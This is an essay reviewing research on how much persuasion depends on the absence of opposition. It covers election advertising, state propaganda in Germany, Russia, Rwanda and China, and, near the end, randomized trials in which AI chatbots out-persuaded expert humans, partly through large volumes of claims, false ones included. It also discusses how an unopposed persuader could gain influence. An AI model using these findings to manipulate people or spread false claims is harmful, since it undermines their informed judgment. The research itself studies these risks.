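The Texas advertisements appear to have persuaded people for less than $5 each. J-PAL estimates that a week of advertising at the highest volume costs about $3 million, and that a five-point shift among 14 million voters means persuading 700,000 people. Estimates of the cost per vote on election day are much higher, at about $125 in races for governor, $200 in Senate races and $170 to $365 in presidential races.

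However, these prices are for different things. Perry's $5 bought an opinion that lasted about a week. Keeping his five points for ten weeks would have cost about $43 per person, if each week's advertising had worked equally well. If he cared only about votes, his best option was to spend everything in the last week, but by then voters would have known more about the race and his rivals would have been advertising too.

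Fading also affects how to read the presidential figures. Spenkuch and Toniatti counted advertisements over sixty days. If each one stops working after a week, only those from the final week could have affected the vote. An advantage of 22 advertisements, spread evenly over sixty days, includes about 2.6 in that week. Those 2.6 would then account for the entire quarter-point gain in vote share, or roughly one point for every ten advertisements.

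| Assumption about presidential advertisements | Gain in vote share per ten extra advertisements seen |
|---|---|
| All sixty days count equally | 0.11 points |
| Only the last week counts | about 1 point |

Perry gained almost five points from at most about ten viewings a week. That is about 40 times the first figure but only about five times the second, so much of the apparent gap between Texas and presidential elections could come from when the effects were measured. However, campaigns bunch their advertisements near election day, which would make the second figure smaller.

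If the effects vanish so quickly, it is also unclear why campaigns advertise months ahead. They may simply be wasting money. Spenkuch and Toniatti suggest instead that advertising may change who votes even after its effect on opinions has faded. For a persuader who wants to change minds, then, a short period without opposition would be useful mainly just before people act.

### Airtime divided by law

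In some countries, the law divides television time between campaigns rather than letting them buy as much as they like, so the candidate with the most money does not automatically get the most exposure.

Da Silveira and De Mello (2011), in *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*, studied Brazilian elections for governor, which go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority in the first round. Some candidates get much more free television time than others in the first round, because the law allots it largely by parties' seats in Congress. The two candidates in the runoff get equal time.

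Da Silveira and De Mello found that television time had a large effect on election results. They compared the first round with the runoff. Suppose candidate A had eight minutes of television time in the first round and candidate B had two, and each has five in the runoff. If television time wins votes, B should gain on A between the rounds. The candidates' looks, records and personalities cannot explain the change, because the same two people are running both times.

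The weaker candidate in this design still gets some airtime. The comparison may also reflect more than the change in airtime. Supporters of the eliminated candidates have to choose again in the runoff, and they may prefer B for reasons unrelated to television. A candidate who reached the runoff with only two minutes of airtime may also have been gaining popularity already.

Mexico offers a similar test. A reform that took effect in 2009 put an independent electoral body in charge of all radio and television advertising in federal campaigns. It divides the time by a formula based on the number of parties and their previous vote shares, and the formula changes for stations in states holding local elections. Radio signals cross state borders, so neighbors in the same state can hear different mixes of party ads.

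Researchers used these differences to study the legislative elections of 2009 and 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's share of AM radio advertisements raised the vote for the conservative PAN by about 3 percentage points, or 11 percent of its usual vote, and the vote for the left-wing PRD by 2.3 points, or 14 percent. The researchers found no effect for the PRI, which had governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century.

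The PRI result is important because it shows that more exposure does not always persuade more voters. A larger share of the airtime brought the party no detectable gain, perhaps because voters already had decades of experience of its rule. The other two parties had governed less, so voters could learn more from their messages.

Spenkuch and Toniatti note that researchers tend to find large advertising effects in newer democracies and small ones in older democracies. Weaker party loyalties in newer democracies could explain this. So could study design, since a legal formula often produces larger and longer-lasting differences in exposure than a few extra commercials do.

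In Brazil's 1989 presidential runoff, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Fernando Collor de Mello had equal advertising time, but a single network, Globo, dominated television news. *Edited Democracy* examines the effect of Globo's edited coverage of a debate between them. It compares how votes changed between the two rounds in different municipalities, and estimates that the coverage reduced Lula's vote share by at least 1.9 percentage points, or more than 1.25 million votes. The loss was greater where more households owned a television.

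Lula could still campaign, but his side could not easily get a reply to everyone who had watched Globo. The study has to separate the effect of the debate coverage from the effect of everything else Globo broadcast in the 32 days between the rounds. To help do this, it also uses opinion polls taken in metropolitan areas around state capitals within a five-day period around the debate.

### Mailings about Oregon's ballot measures

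In 2008, Oregon voters decided on twelve ballot measures on the same day they voted for president. A political group called Defend Oregon wanted four of them to pass and eight to fail. It planned to mail voting guides to 78 percent of the state's households, and it allowed Rogers and Middleton to withhold the guides at random.

The study covered 320,921 registered voters in 700 small and medium-sized precincts, 200 of which received no guides. Targeted households received an average of 1.2 guides, but the mailing moved the vote in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures. Turnout did not change, and neither did the share of voters who left the measures blank, so the guides probably changed how people voted.

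Rogers and Middleton estimate that two of the measures would have passed without the mailing. They extrapolate from a trial that covered about 18 percent of Oregon's households and left out large precincts. If city voters responded less than people in smaller precincts did, the statewide effect would be smaller than estimated. The finding that the guides changed votes in the precincts studied does not depend on this extrapolation.

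The guides may have benefited from being unlike ordinary attack advertisements. They came in versions for progressive, moderate and conservative households. The moderate version was designed to look especially even-handed, though seven donors had supplied 80 percent of the group's budget. Readers who took a guide for neutral advice had less reason to look for the other side's arguments.

A single mailing could change votes on ballot measures even though opponents were free to answer it. The trial did not measure how much they sent. A likely reason for the effect is that voters knew little about most of the questions and had no party labels to follow, as with the ballot measures among the 49 field experiments.

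### Which problems each design solves

Random assignment, as in Texas and Oregon, deals with the first two selection problems. Perry's popularity and his opponents' weaknesses could not differ systematically between markets that got his advertisements early and markets that got them late. Comparisons of neighboring counties do nearly as well, provided that nothing else that affects the vote changes at the border of a television market. The two studies that compared neighboring counties checked this by testing whether future advertising "predicted" past election results. It generally did not, as expected if the comparison was sound.

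Viewers who see ads meant for a neighboring state were not chosen by the campaigns, so studying them avoids the bias that targeting creates. They are still unusual voters, because they live where the presidential result is not in doubt and may have paid less attention. Legal formulas for allocating airtime prevent rich candidates from buying more of it, but the formulas in Brazil and Mexico give more time to parties that did well in past elections. Airtime therefore still depends partly on popularity. Comparing two rounds of an election and using broadcast signals that cross borders are meant to remove that link.

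None of these designs removes the problem of obscurity. A trial can show beyond reasonable doubt that a mailing about an unfamiliar ballot measure worked, but it provides little evidence about mailings on familiar subjects. Comparisons between offices help because they show that advertising has larger effects when voters know less, even where the advertising is fairly balanced.

More importantly for the cancellation explanation, none of these studies randomly assigned whether an opponent could campaign. The Texas and Oregon studies varied one side's messages and did not intervene in the other side's campaign. In the county comparisons, both sides campaigned and the gap between them varied. To measure the effect of an opponent's silence, researchers would need to give the same message to two similar electorates and let the opponent answer in only one.

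Until someone does that, the best guess we can make is to extend the existing estimates. In the places with the most advertising, adults saw more than 450 presidential advertisements in sixty days. If a single candidate had aired all of them, and each had the effect that Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated, the margin would have moved by about ten points, or five points of vote share. That imbalance is far larger than the gaps they observed, and the analysis of 4,500 races showed signs of diminishing returns at very high volumes. For well-known candidates in a campaign of that length, five points is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless an opponent's replies reduce the effect of each advertisement in a way these studies could not detect.

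### How much dominance is worth

| Study and contest | The other side | Why exposure was unequal | Gain for the favored side | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Arceneaux: US president, 2000 | Nearly absent from some viewers' television advertising | Television markets cross state borders | Strong evidence of persuasion | Survey of opinions |
| Spenkuch and Toniatti: US president, 2004–2012 | Outspent | Neighboring counties belong to different markets | About 0.5 points of margin per 22 extra advertisements seen | Election day |
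| Comparison of six US offices, 2000–2018 | Outspent | Neighboring counties belong to different markets | 0.02 points (president) to 0.34 (treasurer) per 100 extra airings | Election day |
| Bird and Peress: US primaries, 2000 | Silent by assumption | Prediction from a model | About 1.5 points for leading candidates per ten positive advertisements seen | Primary vote |
| Gerber and colleagues: Texas governor, 2006 | Probably light; silence not established | Random launch dates and volumes | 4.7 points | Same week; gone a week later |
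| Da Silveira and De Mello: Brazilian governors | Less airtime, then equal airtime | Legal formula | Large | Votes in both rounds |
| Mexican legislature, 2009 and 2012 | Less airtime | Legal formula and signals that cross borders | 2.3 to 3 points for two parties, none for a third | Election day |
| *Edited Democracy*: Brazilian president, 1989 | Active, but with no equal broadcaster | One network's coverage of a debate | At least 1.9 points | Runoff vote |
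| Rogers and Middleton: Oregon ballot measures, 2008 | Free to reply; amount unknown | Random choice of precincts | Effects on ten of twelve measures, two apparently decisive | Election day |

In an American general election, a well-known candidate who goes from equal advertising to a very large advertising lead typically gains about a quarter of a point of the vote. Candidates for lower offices typically gain between about half a point and one point. These figures are half the gains from going from far behind to far ahead. Where voters know less or party loyalties are weaker, a gain of two or three points is more typical. The five-point gain in Texas is the best evidence of a larger effect, but it lasted only about a week.

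Gains of this size can still change who governs. One analysis of the 2000 presidential election estimated that if neither side had advertised, three states would have gone to the other party and the other candidate would have become president. Lazarsfeld and Merton guessed that the vote would come out the same without the two campaigns, but even if the percentages would be nearly the same, the winner could be different.

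## Propaganda where opponents were silenced or absent

In a free election, even a badly outspent candidate can usually answer an opponent. Governments that control broadcasting can silence such replies, so their propaganda comes closest to what Lazarsfeld and Merton meant by monopolization. But it is harder to learn from, because governments that silence their critics usually also frighten everyone else, who may then vote and talk as the government wants without believing its broadcasts.

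Most of the best studies rely on accidents of radio and television reception. A hill can leave one town without a station that a similar town nearby receives. Researchers predict reception from the terrain and each transmitter's position and power, then compare how people behaved in places with and without it. Both towns have the same police and courts, so fear should not create a difference between them unless the broadcasts themselves spread it. But the town without reception still has the government's newspapers and posters, so the comparison shows only what one station added, which could be much less than the effect of all the propaganda together.

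### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler's dictatorship, the government introduced political news on German radio that favored itself. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, radio supported the Nazis instead during the five weeks before the March 5 election.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse radio reception. Under the democratic government, Nazi support grew more slowly where people had access to radio. This effect reversed during the 1933 campaign. As the Nazis consolidated their rule, radio helped them enroll new members. Later it led to more antisemitic acts and more denunciations of Jews by ordinary citizens.

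The reversal is the most convincing part of this evidence. If towns with good reception had merely been richer or more urban, that difference should have helped the same side in both periods. However, other things besides radio also changed in early 1933. After the Reichstag fire on February 27, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. If storm troopers were also more active in towns with good reception, intimidation could explain part of radio's apparent effect. Radio news about the arrests could also have frightened people who would not otherwise have heard about them so soon.

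The increase in party membership is even harder to interpret. So many Germans joined that spring to protect their careers that older members mocked them as the "March fallen". Someone who learned from the radio that the Nazis were firmly in power had a reason to join even if the broadcasts had not changed his opinions.

Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic propaganda was most effective in places with a long tradition of antisemitism, which they identified from historical records, including records of medieval pogroms. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the propaganda reduced support for the Nazi message. Nobody could broadcast a reply in either kind of place, so rival broadcasts cannot explain why the propaganda failed where it did. What people already thought, or what their neighbors would tolerate, limited its effect.

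### Hitler's speeches while opponents could still reply

Before 1933 the Nazis had to campaign against other parties, and they relied heavily on Hitler's speeches. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) collected records of 455 of Hitler's public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler's campaign was much bigger than his rivals' campaigns, so they expected its effects to be easier to detect than those of an American presidential campaign.

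The researchers counted a county as exposed if its main town lay within ten kilometers of a speech. They then paired it with a more distant county that had been about equally likely to receive a visit, judging by its size, past vote, distance from an airfield and similar facts. If the speeches won votes, the Nazi vote should have risen more in the visited counties, but in most elections it did not. Most estimated effects, positive or negative, were under one percent of eligible voters, and few differed clearly from zero. The estimate was negative for the period between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their largest gains.

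Hitler's visits in 1930 had their clearest effect on turnout, which fell by 2.4 percent of the electorate. The Communists appear to have lost votes while the Nazis gained none. Selb and Munzert connect this with violence against opponents around Nazi events. If they are right, the visits kept people from voting without persuading anyone.

Hitler's speeches did help him in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had won 49.5 percent in the first round to Hitler's 30.1. Hindenburg limited the runoff campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the rounds. Selb and Munzert attribute some of them to the speeches, but far too few to have changed the winner.

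Selb and Munzert describe this campaign as unusually short, intense and one-sided. Hitler was unopposed only in the sense that his opponent gave no speeches, as radio was closed to Hitler and mostly hostile to him. The lack of opposing speeches could explain the campaign's effect, but so could its length, because every speech took place within a week of the vote, before its effect had time to fade. Selb and Munzert looked for fading in the other elections by counting only speeches in the final weeks, and the results were inconclusive.

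The null results for Hitler's speeches, unlike those of leaflet trials, could be due to simple cancellation, because everyone in a town knew when he was coming. Selb and Munzert cite a study of Bavaria which found that local Nazis and their opponents both stepped up their activity before his visits, with leaflets, posters and sabotage. A speech might have won over several hundred people while the response to it won back as many. No nationwide record exists of what the opponents did, so Selb and Munzert could conclude only that a visit, together with everything it provoked, had little effect.

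The study also measures only a marginal effect, since the speeches came on top of meetings, marches and leaflets organized by local Nazi branches.

Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only after the party began to control the state, social organizations and the media. Their findings and those of the radio study are consistent with Lazarsfeld and Merton's claim that propaganda works better without replies, but equally consistent with the view that it works better when a government can reward agreement and punish dissent.

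### One dissenting channel in Russia

The Russian parliamentary election of December 1999 comes closer than any of the advertising studies to comparing places where an opponent could answer with places where none could. The government controlled every national television channel except NTV, a private channel that campaigned openly against Unity, the party that supported Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, and the rest got only the government's side on national television.

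In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with areas that could not. After adjusting for measurable differences between the areas, they treated the remaining variation in reception as accidental. NTV's availability reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of Unity's loss may have come from supporters who stayed at home.

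Unity won about 23 percent of the national vote. If the estimate held everywhere NTV was available, silencing the channel would have added about 0.75 × 8.9 = 6.7 points to Unity's share, bringing it to around 30 percent. By comparison, a very large advertising lead in an American presidential election adds about a quarter of a point.

The lack of opposition elsewhere on television is unlikely to explain this whole difference. Unity was only a few months old, so voters had little experience of it. Viewers also saw NTV's news every day for months, whereas an advertisement lasts thirty seconds. Weak prior opinions and heavy exposure could make a channel influential even where it had many independent rivals.

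Some evidence still suggests that the lack of alternatives contributed. *Media and Political Persuasion* (2009), an earlier working-paper version, reports that NTV had a smaller effect on people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news. It had a larger effect on retired people, who watched much more television. Watching NTV also made people more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had stated the same voting intentions a month earlier, so opposition supporters' preference for the channel does not fully explain the result.

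The Bayesian model also predicts that the first critic to reach a one-sided audience has an unusually large effect. Three unanswered messages at 80 raise a voter's weakly held rating of 50 to 72.5, with a precision of 4. A first dissenting message at 20 then lowers the rating by 10.5 points, to (72.5 × 4 + 20) / 5 = 62. If the voter had also heard three earlier dissenting messages at 20, the rating would have been 50 with a precision of 7, and another message at 20 would lower it by only 3.75 points.

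This suggests that a monopoly can be both valuable and fragile. The 8.9 points measure what Unity would have gained if NTV had been silent, but not how many people the government's own broadcasts persuaded, because both groups of voters could watch those. NTV continued to criticize Putin after he became president, and the state-controlled company Gazprom then took over the channel.

Italy provides a similar case without a dictatorship. Silvio Berlusconi controlled most of the country's television channels until digital television added new ones. Guglielmo Barone and two colleagues found in 2015 that his side lost votes where the digital channels arrived, and that the loss was similar in size to the Russian effect. Italian voters knew Berlusconi very well, so the effect can be large even when the party is familiar. But few of the new channels argued against him, and they mostly drew viewers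 away from his. His side may have lost votes just because people heard less from it.

### Russian television in Ukraine

A one-sided broadcaster can also lose people it is trying to win over. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine's government removed Russian channels from cable networks, but ordinary television signals still crossed the border. In a 2018 article, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas used differences in reception among neighborhoods in northeastern Ukraine to study the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, drawing on detailed election results and a survey.

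Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas attribute this mainly to persuasion rather than changes in who voted. The effect was largest among people who already leaned strongly towards Russia, and weaker and to some extent reversed among those who leaned strongly towards the West.

The average effect of such a channel depends on who is watching. Suppose it raises pro-Russian voting by 10 percentage points among voters who lean towards Russia and reduces it by 2 points among the rest. In a district where 40 percent lean towards Russia, pro-Russian voting rises by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points. In a district where only 10 percent do, it falls by 0.8 points. The same national broadcasts could therefore help the campaign in one region and hurt it in another.

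Ukrainians could also watch their own channels, which opposed Russia's account of the war, so Russian television had no monopoly. Pro-Western viewers may have resisted it because Ukrainian news had already answered its claims, or simply because they knew who was speaking. The German evidence makes the second explanation more plausible, since Nazi radio repelled some listeners when domestic opponents had no radio of their own. The main doubt about the Ukrainian estimate is that people with good reception of Russian television may also have had closer ties to Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas tried to remove this problem by comparing places close to one another.

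### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists among Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station with close links to the organizers, encouraged the killings. David Yanagizawa-Drott used the country's hills to predict which villages could receive the station, then compared villages by how many people local courts later prosecuted for taking part.

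In his 2014 article, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, to the station. Broadcasts increased participation by organized militias and ordinary civilians. They also increased militia violence in neighboring villages, and he estimates that these spillovers caused more militia violence than direct reception did.

If the figure of 51,000 is right, radio contributed to a very large number of crimes, but about 90 percent of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM. The state had soldiers, officials and militias, and could distribute weapons and orders without a radio station.

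Researchers disagree about the estimate. Before Yanagizawa-Drott's article appeared, the political scientist Scott Straus had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and in 2007 he argued that radio was not a primary cause of most people's participation. The perpetrators more often described being recruited in person and pressured by other men, and much of the early violence did not match the area where people could hear the station. Straus still thought that radio had influenced some of the most violent men and helped elites coordinate. Convicted killers have reasons to blame pressure from others, so their accounts cannot settle the matter either.

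Gordon Danning criticized the later study in 2018, arguing that predicted RTLM reception is a poor substitute for evidence about who listened and what they heard, and that qualitative evidence about the genocide does not support such a large effect. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure of violence, because courts depended on surviving witnesses. If reception was better in villages that militias could reach more easily, some violence attributed to the broadcasts could instead be due to easier access. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within small areas and adjusted for features such as altitude and distance from roads, which reduces this problem but cannot rule out every such difference.

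Even if his estimate is correct, it does not show that 51,000 people came to hate Tutsis because of the radio. The station broadcast names and locations, told listeners that the authorities approved of killing, and let each listener know that others had heard the same thing. Someone already willing to join an attack, but only if many others joined, might have acted without changing their opinion of Tutsis.

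In a later experiment that supports the distinction, Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. After a year, the reconciliation program had changed how listeners behaved in some situations and what they thought other people considered acceptable, but their personal beliefs had changed little. Radio can therefore alter behavior by changing what people think their neighbors will do or accept.

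### Free access without an audience

The people in the cases so far either could not easily hear an opposing view or heard one because of where they lived. A field experiment in China suggests that giving people access to a monopoly's critics is often not enough to weaken it.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for reaching websites that the government blocked. They followed the students for 18 months and published the results in 2019. Access alone had almost no effect on the students' political knowledge or attitudes. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and almost none of its users spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

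Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit those sites, for instance by paying small rewards for correct answers to quizzes about the sites' stories. These students kept reading the sites after the rewards ended. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the economy and were more willing to say that they would act against the authorities. So the opposing information persuaded at least this group, but most students had not looked for it.

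The students passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if many people gained free access, because few would read sensitive news and those few would inform too few others. The participants attended leading universities, and other people might be more curious or more cautious. Many of the outcomes were also attitudes and intentions that the students reported themselves. These doubts affect the central finding less, because the researchers could observe which sites the students visited.

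Access to foreign media sometimes even helps a dictatorship. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with the Communist government than people around Dresden, where reception was poor. West German television carried plenty of news that contradicted the government, but viewers also watched it for entertainment, which seems to have made life in East Germany more bearable. People in areas with reception also applied less often for permission to leave the country, so the result is less likely to reflect only what people were willing to say in a survey.

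Russia later made critical outlets inconvenient to access instead of banning them entirely. TV Rain, an independent channel, had an average audience of almost 10 million at the end of 2013. In early 2014 the government pressured cable companies to drop it. Anyone with an internet connection and a little money could still watch it online, mostly behind a paywall, but by the end of that year it had only about 60,000 viewers.

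In *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of free access to the channel. Three weeks before Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, they offered free subscriptions to everyone online in 15 cities, randomly chosen from a sample of 42, and advertised the offer on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. On average, the offer had no significant effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party. Turnout and the party's vote rose in districts that had strongly supported it in 2011, while its vote fell slightly where support had been low.

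They also surveyed 1,211 people in other cities before and after the election, and gave a random group free access. Among people who got their news from social media, those who already planned to vote for United Russia became more likely to do so, while its opponents became less likely to. These effects cancelled out on average, though both came from one channel rather than from rival campaigns. Among people who relied on traditional media, free access reduced support for United Russia regardless of how they had planned to vote.

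These results are much less encouraging for critics of a government than those from 1999. The two channels were similarly critical of the authorities, but by 2016 Putin had led the country for most of seventeen years and Russians had firm opinions about him. State television had also spent years attacking TV Rain. A critic who arrives that late faces an audience that has heard the other side many times, some of whom already distrust the critic.

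State television had also kept an appearance of variety. Three days before the election, the main evening news on Channel One and NTV, by then loyal to the government, covered almost the same stories in a different order. A viewer who switched between these two state-controlled channels would not have heard a second opinion. Both reported on American election tactics and alleged doping by American athletes, while TV Rain reported on two Russian corruption scandals.

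### Beliefs, fear and false agreement

When people in a dictatorship say they support the government, they may believe what it tells them or they may be afraid to disagree. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second case preference falsification. If researchers count both groups in a survey as persuaded, they will overstate the effect of propaganda.

Researchers can estimate the gap between stated and actual support with a list experiment. A random half of the participants see a list of three politicians and say how many they support, without saying which. The other half see the same list with the country's leader added. If the first group supports 1.2 politicians on average and the second supports 1.9, about 70 percent must support the leader, although no individual has revealed an opinion of him. If 80 percent say they support him when an interviewer asks directly, roughly 10 percent are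 probably pretending.

The amount of pretense varies. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and found that Putin's real support was about 80 percent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Most of his popularity at the time was apparently sincere, though that does not prove that television produced it. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the government by roughly 25 points. List experiments are imprecise, and frightened people may also give false totals, but both results show that researchers should not assume declared support in a dictatorship is all real or all fake.

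Propaganda can also produce obedience without either belief or a direct threat. Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those more familiar with the government's propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that a government able to fill every newspaper and classroom with its slogans can probably also deal with protesters. The survey shows only an association, so students who already thought the government was strong may have paid more attention to its messages.

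The best evidence that a propaganda monopoly can produce sincere beliefs comes from surveys of Germans in 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after Nazi rule ended. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that people who had grown up under the Nazis were still markedly more antisemitic than people born earlier or later. The difference was largest among those from places where antisemitism had been common before the Nazis. By the time of the surveys, nobody had a reason to feign antisemitism, and social pressure would, if anything, have led people to hide it.

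Radio was only one source of these beliefs. The Nazis also controlled schools and youth organizations, which reached children before they had firm opinions and for years at a time. The effect of schooling is easier to isolate in China, where provinces introduced a new politics curriculum at different dates between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues used these dates to compare students who had studied the new curriculum with those who had just missed it. The new textbooks changed students' views as the government intended, for example by making them more favorable to China's political system and more doubtful about free markets. Students had to pay attention to the material because they needed it to pass their exams.

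Governments can also win support by doing things for people. In another study, Voigtländer and Voth found that opposition to the Nazis fell faster in places where the regime was building new motorways. Propaganda advertised the motorways, so both the construction and the publicity may have contributed.

A monopoly also affects whether people who already agree can act together. Suppose 1,000 people in a city oppose the government, and each would join a protest if at least 200 others did. If they cannot find out about one another, nobody protests. If they all learn that 200 will come, all of them may come, even though nobody has changed their mind. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This suggests that the censors cared more about stopping critics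 from organizing than about stopping people from hearing criticism.

The same mechanism works in a government's favor, as it may have done in Rwanda. When everyone knows that everyone else has heard a broadcast, it can mobilize supporters who were unwilling to act alone.

### What a persuader without coercive power could inherit

A persuader with no control over police, schools or jobs could not frighten people into agreeing, and few people would pretend to agree, because they would have nothing to fear. It also could not silence anyone. In Russia in 1999, a single critical television channel reduced the vote for the government's party by about nine percentage points, and a persuader without power over broadcasting could not take over such a channel. It would have to rely on nobody wanting to reply, or on nobody listening to the reply.

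The second of these is easier to achieve than it sounds. The students in Beijing and the former viewers of TV Rain could have heard another side, but they did not make even a modest effort to find it. A persuader that people already consult every day for non-political reasons could therefore face little effective opposition, even in a country with a free press. This advantage would last only while its critics remained inconvenient or dull. A short period of encouragement was enough to turn some of the students into regular readers.

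An unopposed persuader could have the advantage of speaking first to people with weak opinions. Nazi and Chinese schools had the same advantage, and it is the part of their influence that did not depend on force. Without compulsory lessons, the persuader would have to be useful or entertaining enough to keep its audience's attention for years.

Anyone with a large public audience can coordinate sympathizers by telling them when and where to meet. This is harder for a persuader that speaks to each person separately, because its listeners do not know what others have heard. It could tell each of them that thousands agree, but they would have to believe it. A government's broadcasts do not depend on trust in the same way, because everyone knows that everyone else receives them.

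A persuader that could not punish disagreement would probably face limits at least as strong as those in these cases. Nazi radio repelled people in places without a tradition of antisemitism, and Russian television lost some pro-Western viewers in Ukraine. Both audiences knew whose message they were hearing. A persuader whose listeners did not recognize its purpose might avoid some of that resistance, but it would lose this advantage if they found out.

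## Experiments with AI persuaders that faced little or no opposition

Researchers have run many randomized trials in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds. A typical participant rates a policy from 0 to 100, then chats with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Researchers instruct the model to argue for the policy with some participants and to discuss a non-political topic with the others. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the difference between the two groups is the effect.

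Participants in such a trial can object, but nobody else argues the other side in the few minutes before the second rating. The effects are therefore closer to what an unopposed persuader could achieve than the results of election campaigns are. The match is imperfect because most participants have already heard other arguments about the policy, and because the researchers pay them to listen closely.

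A lack of opposition does not by itself make a persuader's effect large. In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's 2016 advertising trials, most viewers also gave their opinions before any rival could reply, yet the average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by the equivalent of only about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. When an AI conversation has a larger effect, something else must explain the difference, such as the subject, the length of the conversation or the quality of the arguments.

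The AI faced slightly more resistance in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. The 820 participants argued with either another person or a language model in short debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The AI's opponent was also the person whose opinion the researchers were measuring.

### AI against expert humans

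*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) best shows how persuasive an unopposed AI can be. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information.

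All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited group had good reason to try hard, because they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue for. The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
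|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the elite debaters has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the most persuasive individual among the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

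The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restricted version did no better than the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI. So the AI's advantage over experts seems to depend on a medium in which it can say much more than a person can. It might shrink in speech, because people can't take in spoken words that quickly.

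Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. But it can't be the whole explanation. The reported 54 percent increase after coaching implies that debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive.

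False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. The study design did not include an opponent, and a competent one could have corrected many of these claims.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to a professional canvasser, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence. In the framing experiments that Amsalem and Zoizner pooled, effects on behavior were negligible. This result is a notable exception, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy.

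### If an expert argued the other side

No participant heard both an AI and a debater on the same question in one sitting, but the results allow a rough calculation. In the first experiment, the AI moved people by about 12.9 points (the debaters' 8.3 plus its lead of 4.6). Suppose the AI argues for a policy, a debater argues against it to the same people, and the two effects add:

12.9 − 8.3 = 4.6 points in the AI's favor

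On these figures, an opposing expert debater would remove almost two-thirds of the AI's effect. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that both persuaders reach everyone, that neither conversation changes how well the other works, and that debaters can move people as far against the policy as for it. The last assumption favors the debaters, because they had picked the positions they expected to argue best.

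The next table changes the opponent and how many people the opponent reaches.

| Opponent | Share of the AI's audience reached | Net shift in the AI's favor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.9 |
| Randomly recruited layperson | All | 8.2 |
| Elite debater | One in ten | 12.1 |
| Elite debater | All | 4.6 |
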